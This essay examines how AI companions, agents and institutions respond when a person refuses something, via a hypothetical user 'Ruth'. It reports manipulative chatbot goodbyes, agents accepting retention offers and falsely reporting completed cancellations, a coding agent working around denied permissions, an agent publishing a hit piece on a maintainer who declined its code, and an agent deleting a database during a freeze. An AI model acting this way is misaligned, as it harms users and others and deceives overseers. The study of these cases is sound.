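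The third column comes from an experiment in which 1,161 adults each chatted with an AI companion for 15 minutes and were then told to send a goodbye. The chatbot replied either neutrally or with one of five manipulative tactics, and participants could leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes. All five tactics kept people longer than the neutral reply did.

The abstract's "up to 14×" refers to the number of messages participants sent after the chatbot hinted that it had one more thing to say. They sent 3.60 on average, compared with 0.23 after a neutral goodbye, an increase of more than fourteen times the lower figure. The multiple is so large mainly because hardly anyone replied to the neutral goodbye. The corresponding times were 98 and 16 seconds.

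A second experiment, with 1,160 people, tested the same hint after conversations of 5 or 15 minutes. The hint worked equally well after both, so its effect doesn't seem to require much of a relationship.

### Why people stayed

The hint kept people in the conversation by making them curious. The more forceful tactics made people angry, and some wrote back to complain. Enjoyment didn't explain why people stayed. De Freitas and colleagues also read 250 conversations in which someone sent at least one more message after a manipulative reply. About 43 per cent of these people were polite to the chatbot, for example by reassuring it, and three-quarters said again that they were leaving.

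If engagement is measured by the number of messages, those repeated goodbyes increase it. If a developer trained a chatbot to raise that number, a user who typed "I said I'm going" would be rewarding it for ignoring her. Ruth's AI could make a similar mistake if it measured her interest in low-salt food by how often she discussed it, since she might often be saying no.

In a third experiment, 1,137 people read a short exchange with a fictional companion app and rated the company. (This brings the final samples of the three experiments to 3,458, somewhat more than the 3,300 in the abstract.) Participants found all five tactics more manipulative than a neutral goodbye. When the chatbot acted hurt or refused to let the user go, they were more inclined to quit the app, warn others about it, hold the company liable and think it deserved to be sued. When it pressed for an answer, they were more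 inclined only to quit and to warn others. When it suggested that the user was leaving too soon, they were more inclined only to hold the company liable.

Hinting at something more to say had no significant effect on any of these ratings, although it was by far the most effective way to keep people talking. This supports Schmidt's doubt that customers can control a company by leaving it, since they may punish clumsy manipulation but tolerate the most effective kind. However, participants rated an imaginary app after one exchange, and someone who encountered the same tactic every evening might well lose patience with it.

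### How close a goodbye is to a refusal

The participants in the chat experiments said goodbye because the researchers told them to. Some may have been glad to talk a little longer, and the researchers allowed them to. A user who leaves to put her children to bed has her own reason to go, so the experiments may overstate how easily a chatbot could keep her talking. They could also understate how easily it could keep a lonely person who has talked to the same companion for a year.

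A goodbye also ends only one conversation, whereas Ruth's refusal covers her diet from then on. The chatbot changed only its reply. The button for ending the conversation stayed on the screen, and pressing it brought up one request for confirmation. The equivalent for Ruth would be an AI that answered her refusal with another remark about salt. The experiments didn't test what happens when an assistant politely accepts the "no" and then changes the shopping.

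These experiments are somewhat more informative about RECRUITMENT, which also depends on how hard it is to disappoint someone. Many people were polite to a chatbot they had used for only 15 minutes, even after it told them they couldn't leave. Guilt didn't explain why anyone stayed, which De Freitas and colleagues had expected because the acquaintance was so brief. Guilt would probably affect Ruth much more, because she has known her son all his life.

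## How AI agents have handled a refusal

When Ruth says she will not eat less salt, her AI has to record the refusal and check the record before placing her next order. Some developers have published their agents' code, which shows how they intended the agents to handle a refusal. Controlled tests and users' reports show how agents behaved in practice.

### Refusals in the code

Feng and colleagues compared four companion projects, four assistants, one project meant for both purposes and three reusable components. They traced how each handles memory, contact with the user and outside actions. They also distinguished limits that a program enforces from instructions that a language model might not follow. The results of declining an offer differ considerably among four of the projects.

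| Project | What happens after the user declines | What the limit depends on |
|---|---|---|
| N.E.K.O, a companion | The next invitation to play a mini-game comes after a longer wait | A waiting time in the settings |
| Leon, an assistant | It makes similar suggestions less often, with longer gaps | A language model first judging that the reply was a refusal |
| GAIA, an assistant | The model should not repeat the offer | The model following its prompt |
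| Miru, a companion | The user's response goes into a record of the relationship | How the model later reads the record |

If Ruth's AI worked like N.E.K.O, it would bring up low-salt soup again after a delay. N.E.K.O's longer wait applies only to game invitations. It also goes quiet after a goodbye, unlike the companion apps that tried to keep departing users talking. If Ruth's AI worked like Miru, a note that she dislikes health advice could affect how it treats her for months, and Feng and colleagues found no code that would show her the note.

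Two of the reusable components raise further problems. dylan-heartbeat wakes a model after a period of silence and sends whatever it writes to the user's phone, so the model can stay quiet only by producing a set marker that means "do nothing". Ombre-Brain lets memories fade unless they are important, emotionally intense or often recalled. An assistant that stored refusals this way might forget a calm "no" sooner than an angry one, which would give Ruth a reason to refuse angrily.

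Feng and colleagues read these systems' code but did not run it. GAIA's model may follow its prompt every time, and a bug may stop Leon's rule from working. The sample also leaves out commercial assistants, whose code outsiders can't inspect.

The refusals in the table all concern offers and messages. Even a strict limit on suggestions wouldn't prevent SUBSTITUTION, because an AI that swaps the soup without mentioning it hasn't suggested anything. Feng and colleagues recommend storing refusals as configured rules instead of prompt instructions. For Ruth, such a rule would have to cover the grocery order as well as the conversation.

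### Cancelling a subscription

Sometimes an agent has to deliver its user's refusal to someone else, such as a company that doesn't want to lose a customer. *SovereignPA-Bench* (Liu, 2026) tested this with 17 open-weight language models, which anyone can download and run. The user asks the agent to cancel a subscription on a simulated website. In the plain version, the agent goes directly from the account page to a confirmation page. In the obstructed version, the site first lists what the customer will lose, then presents a special offer and a one-month pause. The button for declining both reads "No thanks, I'd rather pay full price elsewhere". An optional survey follows before the confirmation page.

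Liu ran the obstructed version in two forms, 1,343 times each. In one, the user's standing instructions said to cancel outright and accept no offers, discounts, pauses or downgrades. The other left out that rule but kept the same request to cancel. No agent accepted anything when the rule was included, but when it was left out, agents accepted the offer in 58 runs and the pause in 110, a total of one run in eight.

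Only four models accepted an offer or a pause: Gemma-4-E2B in every run, Nemotron-3.5-30B-A3B in 84 per cent, Qwen3.5-2B in 28 per cent and OLMo-3.1-32B in 1 per cent. The other 13 never did, with or without the rule, so the narrow reading of "cancel" was specific to certain models.

Their reading has some basis. Someone who cancels because of the price has refused one deal and might welcome a cheaper one, while someone who no longer wants the service has refused it at any price. A careful assistant could cancel and mention the offer in its report. These agents instead chose the interpretation that favoured the company, and their users stayed subscribed.

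Spelling out the refusal worked very well, but the user's rule named the same tactics the website used. The test doesn't show whether the rule would have worked against a tactic it didn't mention, such as a free gift for staying. A list of forbidden offers has the same weakness as the list of forbidden drugs in the nearest unblocked strategy problem.

Of the 2,686 obstructed runs, 440 ended without a cancellation, and in 184 of those the agent told the user that it had cancelled. Many of these false reports reflect incompetence, since 108 came from Qwen3.5-0.8B, the smallest model, which completed only 28 per cent of the cancellations without obstacles. But Gemma-4-26B-A4B completed every cancellation without obstacles, failed in 13 obstructed runs, and reported success in all 13. Users who believed those reports would have no reason to check and would keep paying for something they had refused.

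Liu's booking tests include a case much like DEFAULT. The users had refused extras in advance by telling their agents not to buy any they hadn't asked for. When the site had already ticked an extra, agents bought it in 11.3 per cent of the bookings where the user didn't want it, but they never did so when the box started empty.

Users had also asked their agents to consult them before sharing two particular details. In 22 per cent of ordinary bookings, agents sent such a detail without asking. When Liu added a checklist to the prompt, this rate fell from 27 to 20 per cent in one model and did not change in another. This supports Feng and colleagues' distinction between an instruction and an enforced limit. The rates are weak evidence about the strongest commercial assistants, because Liu tested none of them and switched off extended reasoning where it was optional.

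### Refusing in advance

If one sentence beforehand can make such a difference, users might benefit from writing their refusals down as rules. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this with 113 people who had no software background. They supervised a simulated agent through a day of 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions or buying an airport lounge pass.

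One group approved or denied every action. Another decided only the cases that an automated reviewer passed on. The third began by choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and reading private information.

The people who wrote rules blocked 40 per cent of the unrequested actions, compared with 60 per cent for those who decided each action individually and 54 per cent for those with the reviewer. The difference from the reviewer's group was not statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. The rule-writers chose "never" for 16 of their 140 rules and "ask" for 114. When the agent asked, they approved 133 of the 199 unrequested actions it put to them, or two-thirds, compared with 40 per cent among people who decided every action. Yan advises caution about this comparison because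 people who had chosen "never" no longer saw those requests. Yan also added participants to the rules group after random assignment had ended.

The "never" rules blocked all 31 of the unrequested actions they covered, but Yan had fixed in advance which rule applied to which action, so the agent had no chance to find a gap. The more useful finding is that people seldom committed themselves to a refusal. Someone who chooses "ask" has not refused, and if they later say yes, they have made a decision, even if a hurried one. If Ruth chose "ask before changing my order", the agent could ask her again every Thursday, and one tired "yes" would let it change that week's soup.

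### What people mean by "deny"

Programmers already answer many permission requests from coding agents, which ask before they run commands or change files. For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. One interviewee was debugging with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, in a mode where it was supposed to ask for permission. The interviewee refused several requests, and after a while Codex stopped asking but kept working. "It worked around what I hadn't allowed it to do," the interviewee said.

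Salerno and colleagues don't conclude that the agent bypassed the limit, since agents often look for another way after a denial and users often want them to. Suppose a programmer won't let an agent open a file of passwords. If the agent finds a way to do the job without a password, it is acting much like the Johns Hopkins surgeons who operate without transfusions. If it finds the same password in an old log, the denial has achieved nothing. The interviewee couldn't tell which kind of workaround Codex had used. Salerno and colleagues want permission tools to let people specify whether they are refusing one action, such as reading the file, or a whole approach, such as anything that needs the password.

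A user can also refuse to let an agent do something without objecting to its being done. When an agent asks to delete files, the same interviewee asks why and, if the reason is good, prefers to delete them by hand. Other denials depend on the agent's reasons. In the survey, 67 per cent of respondents were less willing to grant a request that didn't fit the task, and a good explanation might change their minds. An explanation probably wouldn't persuade the 62 per cent who said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data. A system that records all of these as "denied" loses information it needs when it looks for another way to do the task.

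Salerno and colleagues recommend that limits stay in force when an agent changes its plan, but they didn't measure how often that happens. Yan built a mechanism that could help by sitting between the agent and its tools. It uses a language model to label each tool by what it can do, then applies the user's rule to every tool with the relevant label. A rule such as "never delete anything" then covers the second deletion command the agent finds as well as the first. In a simulation, the mechanism let through 14 per cent of the tools that a "never" rule should have blocked.

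It would also be too coarse for Ruth. The labels describe a tool in general, not what the agent is using it for, so a rule could block every edit to her order but couldn't treat a low-salt swap differently from a replacement for sold-out bread.

Feng and colleagues interviewed ten women who had built or modified their own AI companions. One found that her agent had altered files on her computer and broken its own messaging connection. She then made its access read-only, a broad but simple limit that should hold whatever the agent plans. Like most of the enforced limits in those interviews, it was added only after the damage had occurred.

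### The agent and the maintainer

In February 2026 MJ Rathbun, an AI agent running on the open-source program OpenClaw, offered a small speed improvement to matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, turned the code down. The project requires a human who can show that they understand any new code, and Daring Fireball's *An OpenClaw AI Agent Wrote and Published a Hit Piece* (2026) quotes him as saying that closing the request was routine. The agent responded with a link to a blog post it had written attacking him (Willison, 2026). It had searched for information about Shambaugh and accused him of discriminatory gatekeeping, according to *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026). Tom's Hardware's *Rogue OpenClaw AI wrote and published 'hit piece' on a Python developer* reported that the agent later apologised.

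Shambaugh gives a further reason for refusing in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. The maintainers had set this task aside to teach new programmers, and an agent would get nothing from the lesson. He had spent longer writing the task up than making the change himself would have taken. He objected to who did the work, so better code would not have answered his objection. The agent could have accommodated him by leaving the task to a beginner and asking its owner to review and explain some other contribution. The maintainers later decided that the speed gain was too fragile to be worth having, so they wouldn't have accepted the code from anyone.

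Shambaugh describes the post as an attempt to shame him into accepting the code. He could still refuse, but refusing now meant facing a public accusation of prejudice, which put pressure on him through his social surroundings. RECRUITMENT works similarly, except that Ruth would face pressure from one son rather than from strangers online. The post did not get the code into matplotlib, but it seems to have persuaded some people. Shambaugh estimates that about a quarter of the comments he saw took the agent's side, generally where somebody had linked directly to its blog, though this is only his impression of his own critics.

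The agent's instructions are only partly known. An OpenClaw agent has a "soul" document that describes its personality, and both the owner and the agent can edit it. The default text includes "be genuinely helpful", "have opinions" and "be resourceful before asking". Before the owner came forward, Shambaugh thought that someone might have told the agent to attack him or to retaliate against anyone who crossed it, or that the attack might have resulted from the soul document without any such instruction.

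The owner later contacted him anonymously. According to a copy of his account on Longterm Wiki, the owner called the agent a social experiment to test whether it could contribute to open-source scientific software. The owner had switched between models from several providers, and didn't explain why the agent kept running for six days after the attack. The owner's anonymous claims are hard to check, and the stated purpose doesn't establish whether anyone prompted the post.

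Shambaugh thinks it makes little difference whether a person prompted the attack, because such agents make harassment easy to carry out and hard to trace either way. He is right about the harm, but the two cases differ. If the owner asked for the post, a person used software to pressure another person. If nobody asked, the agent found its own way to penalize a refusal, and a developer would need to prevent that even if every user meant well.

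404 Media's *An AI Agent Was Banned From Creating Wikipedia Articles* reports that a similar agent wrote several blog posts complaining that Wikipedia's editors had banned it from contributing. People who are refused are entitled to complain, and a post that gives reasons against a policy leaves the editors free to keep the policy. Digging up material about the volunteer who refused is much closer to a threat.

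### How often, and with what aim

Wang and colleagues studied 695 incidents from two public databases of AI failures. They classify the matplotlib attack as "task overreach" because the agent was supposed to contribute code but attacked a man's reputation. That category is based on how an agent's actions differ from what its user wanted, so it leaves out the outsider's refusal. In some other incidents, the AI disobeyed directly instead of working around a refusal. Replit's coding agent deleted a company's database during an explicit freeze on changes, and the Replika chatbot continued its sexual advances after users had rejected them.

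Such a collection can't show how often agents circumvent refusals, and Wang and colleagues say their counts in general can't be read as rates. The databases contain failures that somebody noticed and reported, and nobody reports the refusals that agents respect. A household AI that quietly changed a customer's soup would probably never appear in them. The Codex story doesn't show how often such behaviour occurs either. Salerno and colleagues dropped a question about unexpected behaviour from their survey because the fixed answers felt too restrictive. Liu's tests do yield rates, but only for a scripted website and a user who never loses patience.

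It is harder still to show that any of these systems was trying to get the result someone had refused. Codex may only have been trying to fix the bug. The models that accepted a pause may have misunderstood "cancel", and those that falsely reported success may have lost track of which page they were on. Carroll, Chan and colleagues' test for planning, in which researchers change what an action achieves and see whether the system adapts, could help distinguish these explanations. To run it on MJ Rathbun, researchers would need its soul document as it stood that day. They would also need the model it was using, but its owner had been switching between several.

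## Cases and rules from medicine, employment, online services and AI developers

Long before software agents could, care homes, employers and websites were changing the surroundings of people who had said no, and courts and lawmakers have had to decide when this is allowed. Their cases differ from the soup example, but some of the practices closely resemble what Ruth's AI might do.

### Medicine hidden in food

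Covert medication means giving someone a drug without their knowledge, usually in food or drink. It is a form of SUBSTITUTION. In England and Wales, staff may generally do this only to a person who lacks the capacity to decide about the drug. An adult with capacity can refuse treatment for any reason or none, and treating her anyway is unlawful. The main exception is that mental health law lets doctors treat some detained patients for a mental disorder without their consent.

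Under the Mental Capacity Act 2005, staff must presume that an adult has capacity until someone shows otherwise, and an unwise decision isn't enough to show that she lacks it. The Act also lets people refuse a treatment in advance. If the refusal is valid and covers the treatment, staff must follow it after the person loses capacity, so they can't wait until a patient is confused and then hide the drug in her food. Ruth has the capacity to decide what she eats, so SUBSTITUTION would fail under these rules even if low-salt soup were good for her heart.

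Lack of capacity alone does not justify hiding a person's medicine. According to Open Justice Court of Protection's *Covert medication of persons lacking capacity* (2023), the medicine must be essential to the person's health and wellbeing, and staff must have tried every other option, including different medicines and different ways of giving them. Staff should record the decision in a management plan and consider whether a hidden sedative is helping to deprive the person of liberty. Many of the options they must try first accommodate the refusal, since someone who spits out a large tablet may be willing to swallow a liquid.

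A 2016 case shows what can go wrong when staff do have grounds to hide a drug. AG was 92 and lived in a care home under an official authorisation to deprive her of her liberty. Garden Court Chambers' *Guidance on covert administration of medication* recounts that she challenged the authorisation, and the proceedings revealed that the home was medicating her covertly. The law firm DAC Beachcroft identifies the hidden drugs as thyroxin, which she needed to avoid becoming seriously unwell, and promethazine, which has a sedative effect. The assessor had known about them, but the authorisation still ran for the maximum 12 months without conditions.

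In February 2015 a doctor prescribed a third drug, diazepam, and staff hid that too. CASCAIDr's *AG (by her litigation friend the Official Solicitor) v BMBC & SNH* (2017) reports that hardly anyone recorded or discussed the change. Nobody clearly decided that it was in AG's best interests or reviewed the authorisation, so nobody considered whether the case for hiding diazepam was as strong as the case for hiding thyroxin. It was also unclear how much AG's appointed representative knew or could have found out.

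The judge made no findings of fact about AG's treatment, but he issued guidance for later cases. *Covert medication and deprivation of liberty*, from Mental Capacity Law and Policy, quotes him as saying all sides agreed that medicines should be given covertly only in exceptional circumstances. The guidance calls for regular reviews, and for a new one whenever a covertly given medicine changes.

Thyroxin kept AG well. A sedative may help a resident too, but it also makes her easier to look after, which gives a care home its own reason to use it. Once staff were hiding one drug, adding another took very little effort. Similarly, if Ruth's AI made one secret swap in her kitchen for an excellent reason, it could easily make the next for a weaker one.

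Hiding treatment from a patient also tends to mean hiding it from other people. *Closed proceedings & covert medication* (Davidson, 2022) criticises a case in which the Court of Protection, which decides for adults who lack capacity, authorised covert hormone medication for a young woman. It did so in closed proceedings that excluded her mother, who was a party to the case. Davidson's concerns include the lack of disclosure and the right to family life. The court had an obvious reason to exclude the mother, since the daughter might have found out through her, but it also excluded the person most likely to object.

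In December 2016, the same court approved giving medicine by deception. Family Law's *Court of Protection approves administration of medication by deception* stresses that such plans need particular scrutiny. It is bad to say nothing about the powder in someone's tea, and worse for a nurse to say no when she asks whether there is anything in it. Ruth's AI would be in the nurse's position as soon as Ruth asked why the soup tasted different.

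### Doors disguised as walls

Some dementia units disguise their exits with a mural, a mirror or a cover over the door handle, or lay strips of tape on the floor that a resident may take for a barrier. Cochrane's *No evidence that subjective barriers prevent wandering of cognitively impaired people* calls these "subjective barriers" because they look like an obstruction only to someone with a cognitive impairment. The case for them is that residents who wander off can come to harm, and that the usual alternatives (locks, restraints and drugs) can be harmful too. A mural is also inexpensive and doesn't leave residents struggling with a locked door.

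The evidence that these barriers work is poor. Hussian and Brown reported in 1987 on a small study in which a grid of tape on the floor kept many patients away from a door. Chafetz found in 1990 that a similar grid didn't stop patients from leaving through glass doors, where they could presumably see outside. The Cochrane reviewers found no controlled trials and considered the other experiments unsatisfactory. They concluded only that there was no evidence that the barriers prevent wandering, which leaves open the possibility that some do.

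A mural that does keep a resident indoors circumvents a refusal only if she has made one. A resident walking towards the door may be looking for the toilet, or for a bus to a house she sold years ago. But if she has told the staff that she won't stay indoors, the mural keeps her in without changing her mind, and less obviously than a bolt would.

Defenders can reply that a mural stops only the people who need stopping, because anyone who recognises the door can walk through it. This reverses Bovens's test of the watchful person, since the barrier works only on those who can't detect it. It also sorts people by whether they can recognise a disguised door rather than whether they understand the danger of a main road, so a resident with a clear mind and bad eyesight might stay inside for no good reason. An AI that changed Ruth's basket only on evenings when she was too tired to read it would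 be relying on the same kind of barrier.

Another objection applies even if the resident can't decide safely for herself. A mural does nothing about why she wants to go out. If she is restless, a walk with a member of staff or time in an enclosed garden might relieve that and still keep her safe. These cost more than a mural, and a home has less reason to pay for them once a mural has stopped residents from leaving.

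### Making someone resign

Suppose an employer wants a worker to leave, and she refuses. He puts her on night shifts that her contract doesn't allow, cuts her pay and humiliates her in meetings until she resigns. Under British law she may be able to claim constructive dismissal, in which a tribunal treats her resignation as a dismissal by the employer.

Unreasonable treatment by an employer is not enough to make a resignation count as a dismissal. In *Western Excavating v Sharp* (1977), Sharp had lost five days' pay for taking an afternoon off without permission. He was short of money, his employer wouldn't give him an advance or a loan, and he resigned to get his holiday pay. The Court of Appeal held that he had not been dismissed, because the employer had not broken the contract. To succeed, a worker must show a breach that goes to the root of the contract, and must resign in response to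 it without waiting so long that she seems to have accepted it.

The relevant term is often one that judges read into every employment contract. An employer must not, without reasonable and proper cause, behave in a way likely to destroy or seriously damage the trust between the two sides. Tribunals judge this objectively, so an employer can break the term without meaning to drive anyone out. The United States Supreme Court took a similar approach to intention in *Green v. Brennan* (2016), a discrimination case. A worker must show that conditions would have compelled a reasonable person to resign, but she doesn't have to show that the employer intended her to.

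This is useful for thinking about an AI whose intentions are obscure, because a tribunal looks at what the employer did and how it affected the worker's choice. It can accept that she wrote the resignation letter herself and meant it, and still attribute the end of the job to the employer. In REMOVAL, if Ruth gives up salty soup because she can't carry it home, one could likewise attribute the decision to the AI, even though she made it herself.

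The legal threshold is too high for the analogy to hold. The law allows a good deal of ordinary unpleasantness at work, and a preselected basket is nowhere near a serious breach of contract. If an AI could do anything short of making life with it intolerable, DEFAULT would be permissible every time. The analogy also fits secret changes badly, because a worker has to resign in response to what her employer did, and Ruth can't respond to a swap she hasn't noticed.

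The employer also may have proper business reasons to change shifts that have nothing to do with the woman who dislikes them, whereas Ruth's AI has access to her groceries only to carry out her choices. The usual remedy for constructive dismissal is money after the worker has left, but Ruth would rather keep the assistant and have her soup.

### Asking again online

Employment law has no rule about how often an employer may ask for the same concession, but EU law on online services does address repeated requests. Article 25 of the Digital Services Act forbids online platforms from designing or running their interfaces in ways that deceive or manipulate users, or otherwise materially impair their ability to make free and informed decisions. It also lets the European Commission issue guidelines on specific practices, including repeatedly asking users to make a choice they have already made,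 especially through pop-ups.

The article gives repeated asking as an example under a general ban and sets no fixed number of days or requests. It doesn't apply to practices that EU consumer law or data protection law already covers. It is written for platforms that spread information to the public, so it probably wouldn't apply to a private assistant in Ruth's kitchen.

The Digital Markets Act is more exact, but it binds only "gatekeepers", very large technology companies that the European Commission has designated. Under Article 5(2), a gatekeeper needs a user's consent to combine her personal data across its services. If she refuses or withdraws consent, the gatekeeper may repeat the request for the same purpose only once within a year, so it can't show her a pop-up every week.

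Article 13 also bars a gatekeeper from undermining its obligations through any kind of behaviour, including behavioural techniques and interface design. A gatekeeper may not give people a worse service because they used the choices the Act gives them, or make those choices unduly difficult, for example by presenting them in a biased way. Of the laws discussed here, this one comes closest to a rule against circumvention. If it applied to household assistants and groceries, an AI would probably violate it by demanding two extra confirmations for every salty item, or by accepting Ruth's refusal but then starting to deliver her orders late.

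### Meta and the price of refusing

In November 2023 Meta began requiring Facebook and Instagram users in the EU who refused the use of their personal data for personalised advertising to pay a monthly subscription for a version without ads. Users who agreed could keep using the services for free.

The Commission decided on 23 April 2025 that this broke the Digital Markets Act and fined Meta €200 million. SCL's *European Commission finds Meta in breach of the Digital Markets Act* (2025) explains that people who refuse consent must have access to a less personalised but equivalent alternative. A paid service without ads did not count as one. The Commission also found that users could not freely consent to having their data combined, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission fines Apple and Meta for not complying with the DMA*.

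Meta could argue that charging people who refuse personalised ads respects their refusal. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice had written, in a case about Meta's data processing, that people who refuse should have an equivalent alternative, "if necessary for an appropriate fee". Advertising pays for Facebook, and Meta earns less from someone who refuses personalised ads. On this view, a fee that covers the difference lets her refuse without Meta having to subsidise her.

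Critics saw Meta's subscription model as charging people for a right. EUbusiness carried a statement that the model forced people either to pay for privacy or to consent to extensive commercial surveillance. Pettit would say that Meta had replaced the option of refusing with a more expensive one. If someone can't afford the subscription and her whole family is on Facebook, her agreement is very weak evidence that she doesn't mind the tracking.

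A fee for refusing is easier to defend if it covers what the refusal costs the other side than if it is meant to push people back to "yes". Ordering Ruth's soup costs her assistant's company nothing extra, so a €2 fee on salty items would almost certainly be a way to pressure her. But the Commission didn't need to decide Meta's intent, because the missing alternative was enough to rule against it.

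The decision covers only March to November 2024. As the International Center for Law & Economics' *A First Take on the European Commission's DMA Decision Against Meta* notes, it does not cover the free version Meta added that November, which Meta said used less personal data. The statement in EUbusiness complained that the new version still tracked people. In December 2025 the European Commission (2025) acknowledged a further undertaking by Meta to let users choose, from January 2026, between sharing all their data for fully personalised ads and sharing less for more limited personalisation. The Commission planned to collect evidence on how this worked in practice. Meta had asked the EU's General Court in July 2025 to annul the decision, according to *Meta's €200M DMA fine over 'pay or consent'*, which lists the case as under appeal.

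### How long a website must wait

Most websites don't belong to gatekeepers, and EU cookie rules don't generally make them wait before asking again. Under the Commission's proposed Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law, a site could not repeat a declined request "for the same purpose" for at least six months. The law firm Osborne Clarke found this provision convincing but wondered how people would interpret "the same purpose". A site that was denied consent for "advertising" might ask the next day for consent to "measuring our partners' campaigns". Ruth's AI could do the same by talking about her kidneys without mentioning salt.

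The Commission also wanted browsers to be able to send a refusal automatically, so that people could refuse once instead of on every site. PPC Land's *EU Council drops cookie signal after Google lobbying* reported that a Council draft from June 2026 dropped the signal but kept the six-month block and a single-click refusal. Max Schrems of the privacy group noyb said the tracking industry was "so terrified of consumers being able to simply say 'no'". Lewiatan (2026), a Polish business confederation, had argued that browser-level consent would create new gatekeepers without curing banner fatigue, and it wanted the six-month block revised as well.

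The Council, which represents the member states, agreed its position on 21 October 2026, with the wait reduced to four months, as Rijo (2026) reported in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*. None of this is law yet. Cornelißen (2026), in *Daten-Omnibus*, expects Parliament to settle its own position around February 2027. The two sides must then negotiate, and any part of the text could change.

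A fixed wait is much easier to check than a general ban on manipulation, but it treats a refusal as something that wears off. That may be tolerable for cookies, where a site's practices change and one more click does little harm. Ruth, however, would not expect her "no" to less salt to expire in February. A wait also restricts only requests. A site that stopped asking and tracked users anyway would be breaking a different rule, the one that requires consent. For an AI that can act without asking, the consent rule matters much more than the length of the wait.

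### What OpenAI tells its models

On 29 October 2026, OpenAI revised its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. One of the new version's five core values is human agency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new text with the old and found a new note that bears directly on Ruth. Under this note, GPT, as the Spec now calls the model, should not get around restrictions or prohibitions by delegating or acting indirectly, and RECRUITMENT is delegation almost by definition.

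The Spec also limits how GPT may use guesses about what people would want on reflection. If a user might later regret sending an angry email, GPT can point this out and help her think, but it should not treat "its prediction of what the user might eventually decide" as though she had already decided it. This rules out the most tempting defence of DEFAULT, that Ruth will be glad of the low-salt soup in a year. Groll made much the same objection to the doctor who decided on Bob's behalf.

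Ruth has arguably not prohibited anything. "I won't cut down on salt" is a statement about what she will do, and taken literally, it doesn't tell the model to leave the basket alone. But under the Spec, models should follow the spirit of an instruction as well as the letter, and Ruth fairly plainly wants the basket left alone.

How long the refusal lasts depends on what OpenAI calls the chain of command, its ranking of whose instructions take priority. Under the previous version, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), an instruction stands until a later message of the same rank contradicts it or makes it irrelevant. When in doubt, the model should assume that the earlier context still matters. Mowshowitz reports that the hierarchy is fundamentally unchanged, so Ruth's "no" does not expire after a set time, unlike a refusal of cookies. It might still get lost in practice because, according to the 2025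 version, ChatGPT shortens conversations that grow too long, favouring the newest and most relevant parts, and the user may not be aware of this.

The ranking also places developers, the businesses that build products on OpenAI's models, above users, which Ruth may not like. If the company behind her assistant instructs the model not to order salty food, that instruction overrides hers unless it conflicts with one of OpenAI's own higher rules. In 2025 OpenAI explained that it gives developers broad latitude because it trusts that those who restrict users too much will be "less competitive in an open market". Schmidt's doubts about whether customers can control companies by leaving apply fully here. But OpenAI also says it will not allow its models to be used for manipulation or for undermining human autonomy, and Mowshowitz found these red lines unchanged. They should stop a developer from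 instructing the model to use SUBSTITUTION, though it is much harder to argue that they cover an openly announced REMOVAL.

The table gives a reasonable reading of the rules for a Ruth who has refused to eat less salt, however good the food is.

| Response | Under OpenAI's rules | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| OFFER | Allowed, since GPT may raise an opportunity she might want | How many times it may do so |
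| DEFAULT | Ruled out as indirect action, if her "no" covers the basket | Whether a vague "no" does cover it |
| SUBSTITUTION | Ruled out, and dishonest as well | Very little |
| REMOVAL | Ruled out if it is the AI's own idea | Whether a developer may order it |
| RECRUITMENT | Ruled out as delegation | What the AI may tell her son if he asks |
| FORBEARANCE | Allowed | Whether to mention an alarming blood pressure reading |

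The Spec also says models should control and communicate side effects, which supports putting a note beside the cheap own-brand soup that happens to contain less salt. Mowshowitz regrets that this principle, which once had the highest rank, can now be overridden by users. The change may be harmless for Ruth, because she would have to override the principle herself.

His main criticism is that many of the Spec's new examples have answers that are obvious for several reasons at once, so a model learns little from them about difficult cases. SUBSTITUTION is that kind of example, since it is secret, dishonest and contrary to what she ordered. A model would learn more from DEFAULT. He also contrasts the Spec's rules of action with Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude, which emphasizes character and virtue more. A model with good character might avoid involving Ruth's son without needing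 a rule about delegation, though an outsider could check whether a model had broken a rule more easily than whether it had good character.

OpenAI says its models do not yet fully follow the Spec.

### What each field protects

| Field | What the rules protect | What they mainly object to | How long a "no" lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | A capable adult's decision about her own body | Treating her without consent, openly or in secret | Until she changes it, and sometimes beyond her loss of capacity |
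| Employment | A worker's contract, and her freedom from being driven out of her job | A serious breach that she answers by resigning | No fixed period |
| Online services | A user's free choice, especially about her data | Pestering, obstructive design and the lack of an equivalent alternative | A year for gatekeepers, with one repeat allowed; four months for cookies if the Council gets its way |
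| OpenAI's Model Spec | A person's ability to direct the model and decide for herself | Indirect action, and predictions treated as decisions | Until she contradicts it, unless a developer outranks her |

Medicine gives the strongest protection to people who have capacity and allows the most drastic secrecy towards those who lack it, so the assessment of capacity is very important. A household AI should have no power to make that assessment, because it could then bypass every other safeguard by declaring Ruth confused whenever she asked for crisps.

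Only the online rules take the number of attempts into account, so they fit DEFAULT, which recurs, better than medical law does. They are much less useful for RECRUITMENT. Employment law doesn't help much there either, although colleagues can make a job miserable on a manager's behalf. OpenAI's ban on delegation addresses RECRUITMENT more directly than any other rule from the four fields.

It also has the weakest enforcement. AG had a court, a worker can go to a tribunal, and the Commission could fine Meta. If Ruth's assistant ignores the Model Spec, she can complain to the company that wrote the document and can change it.
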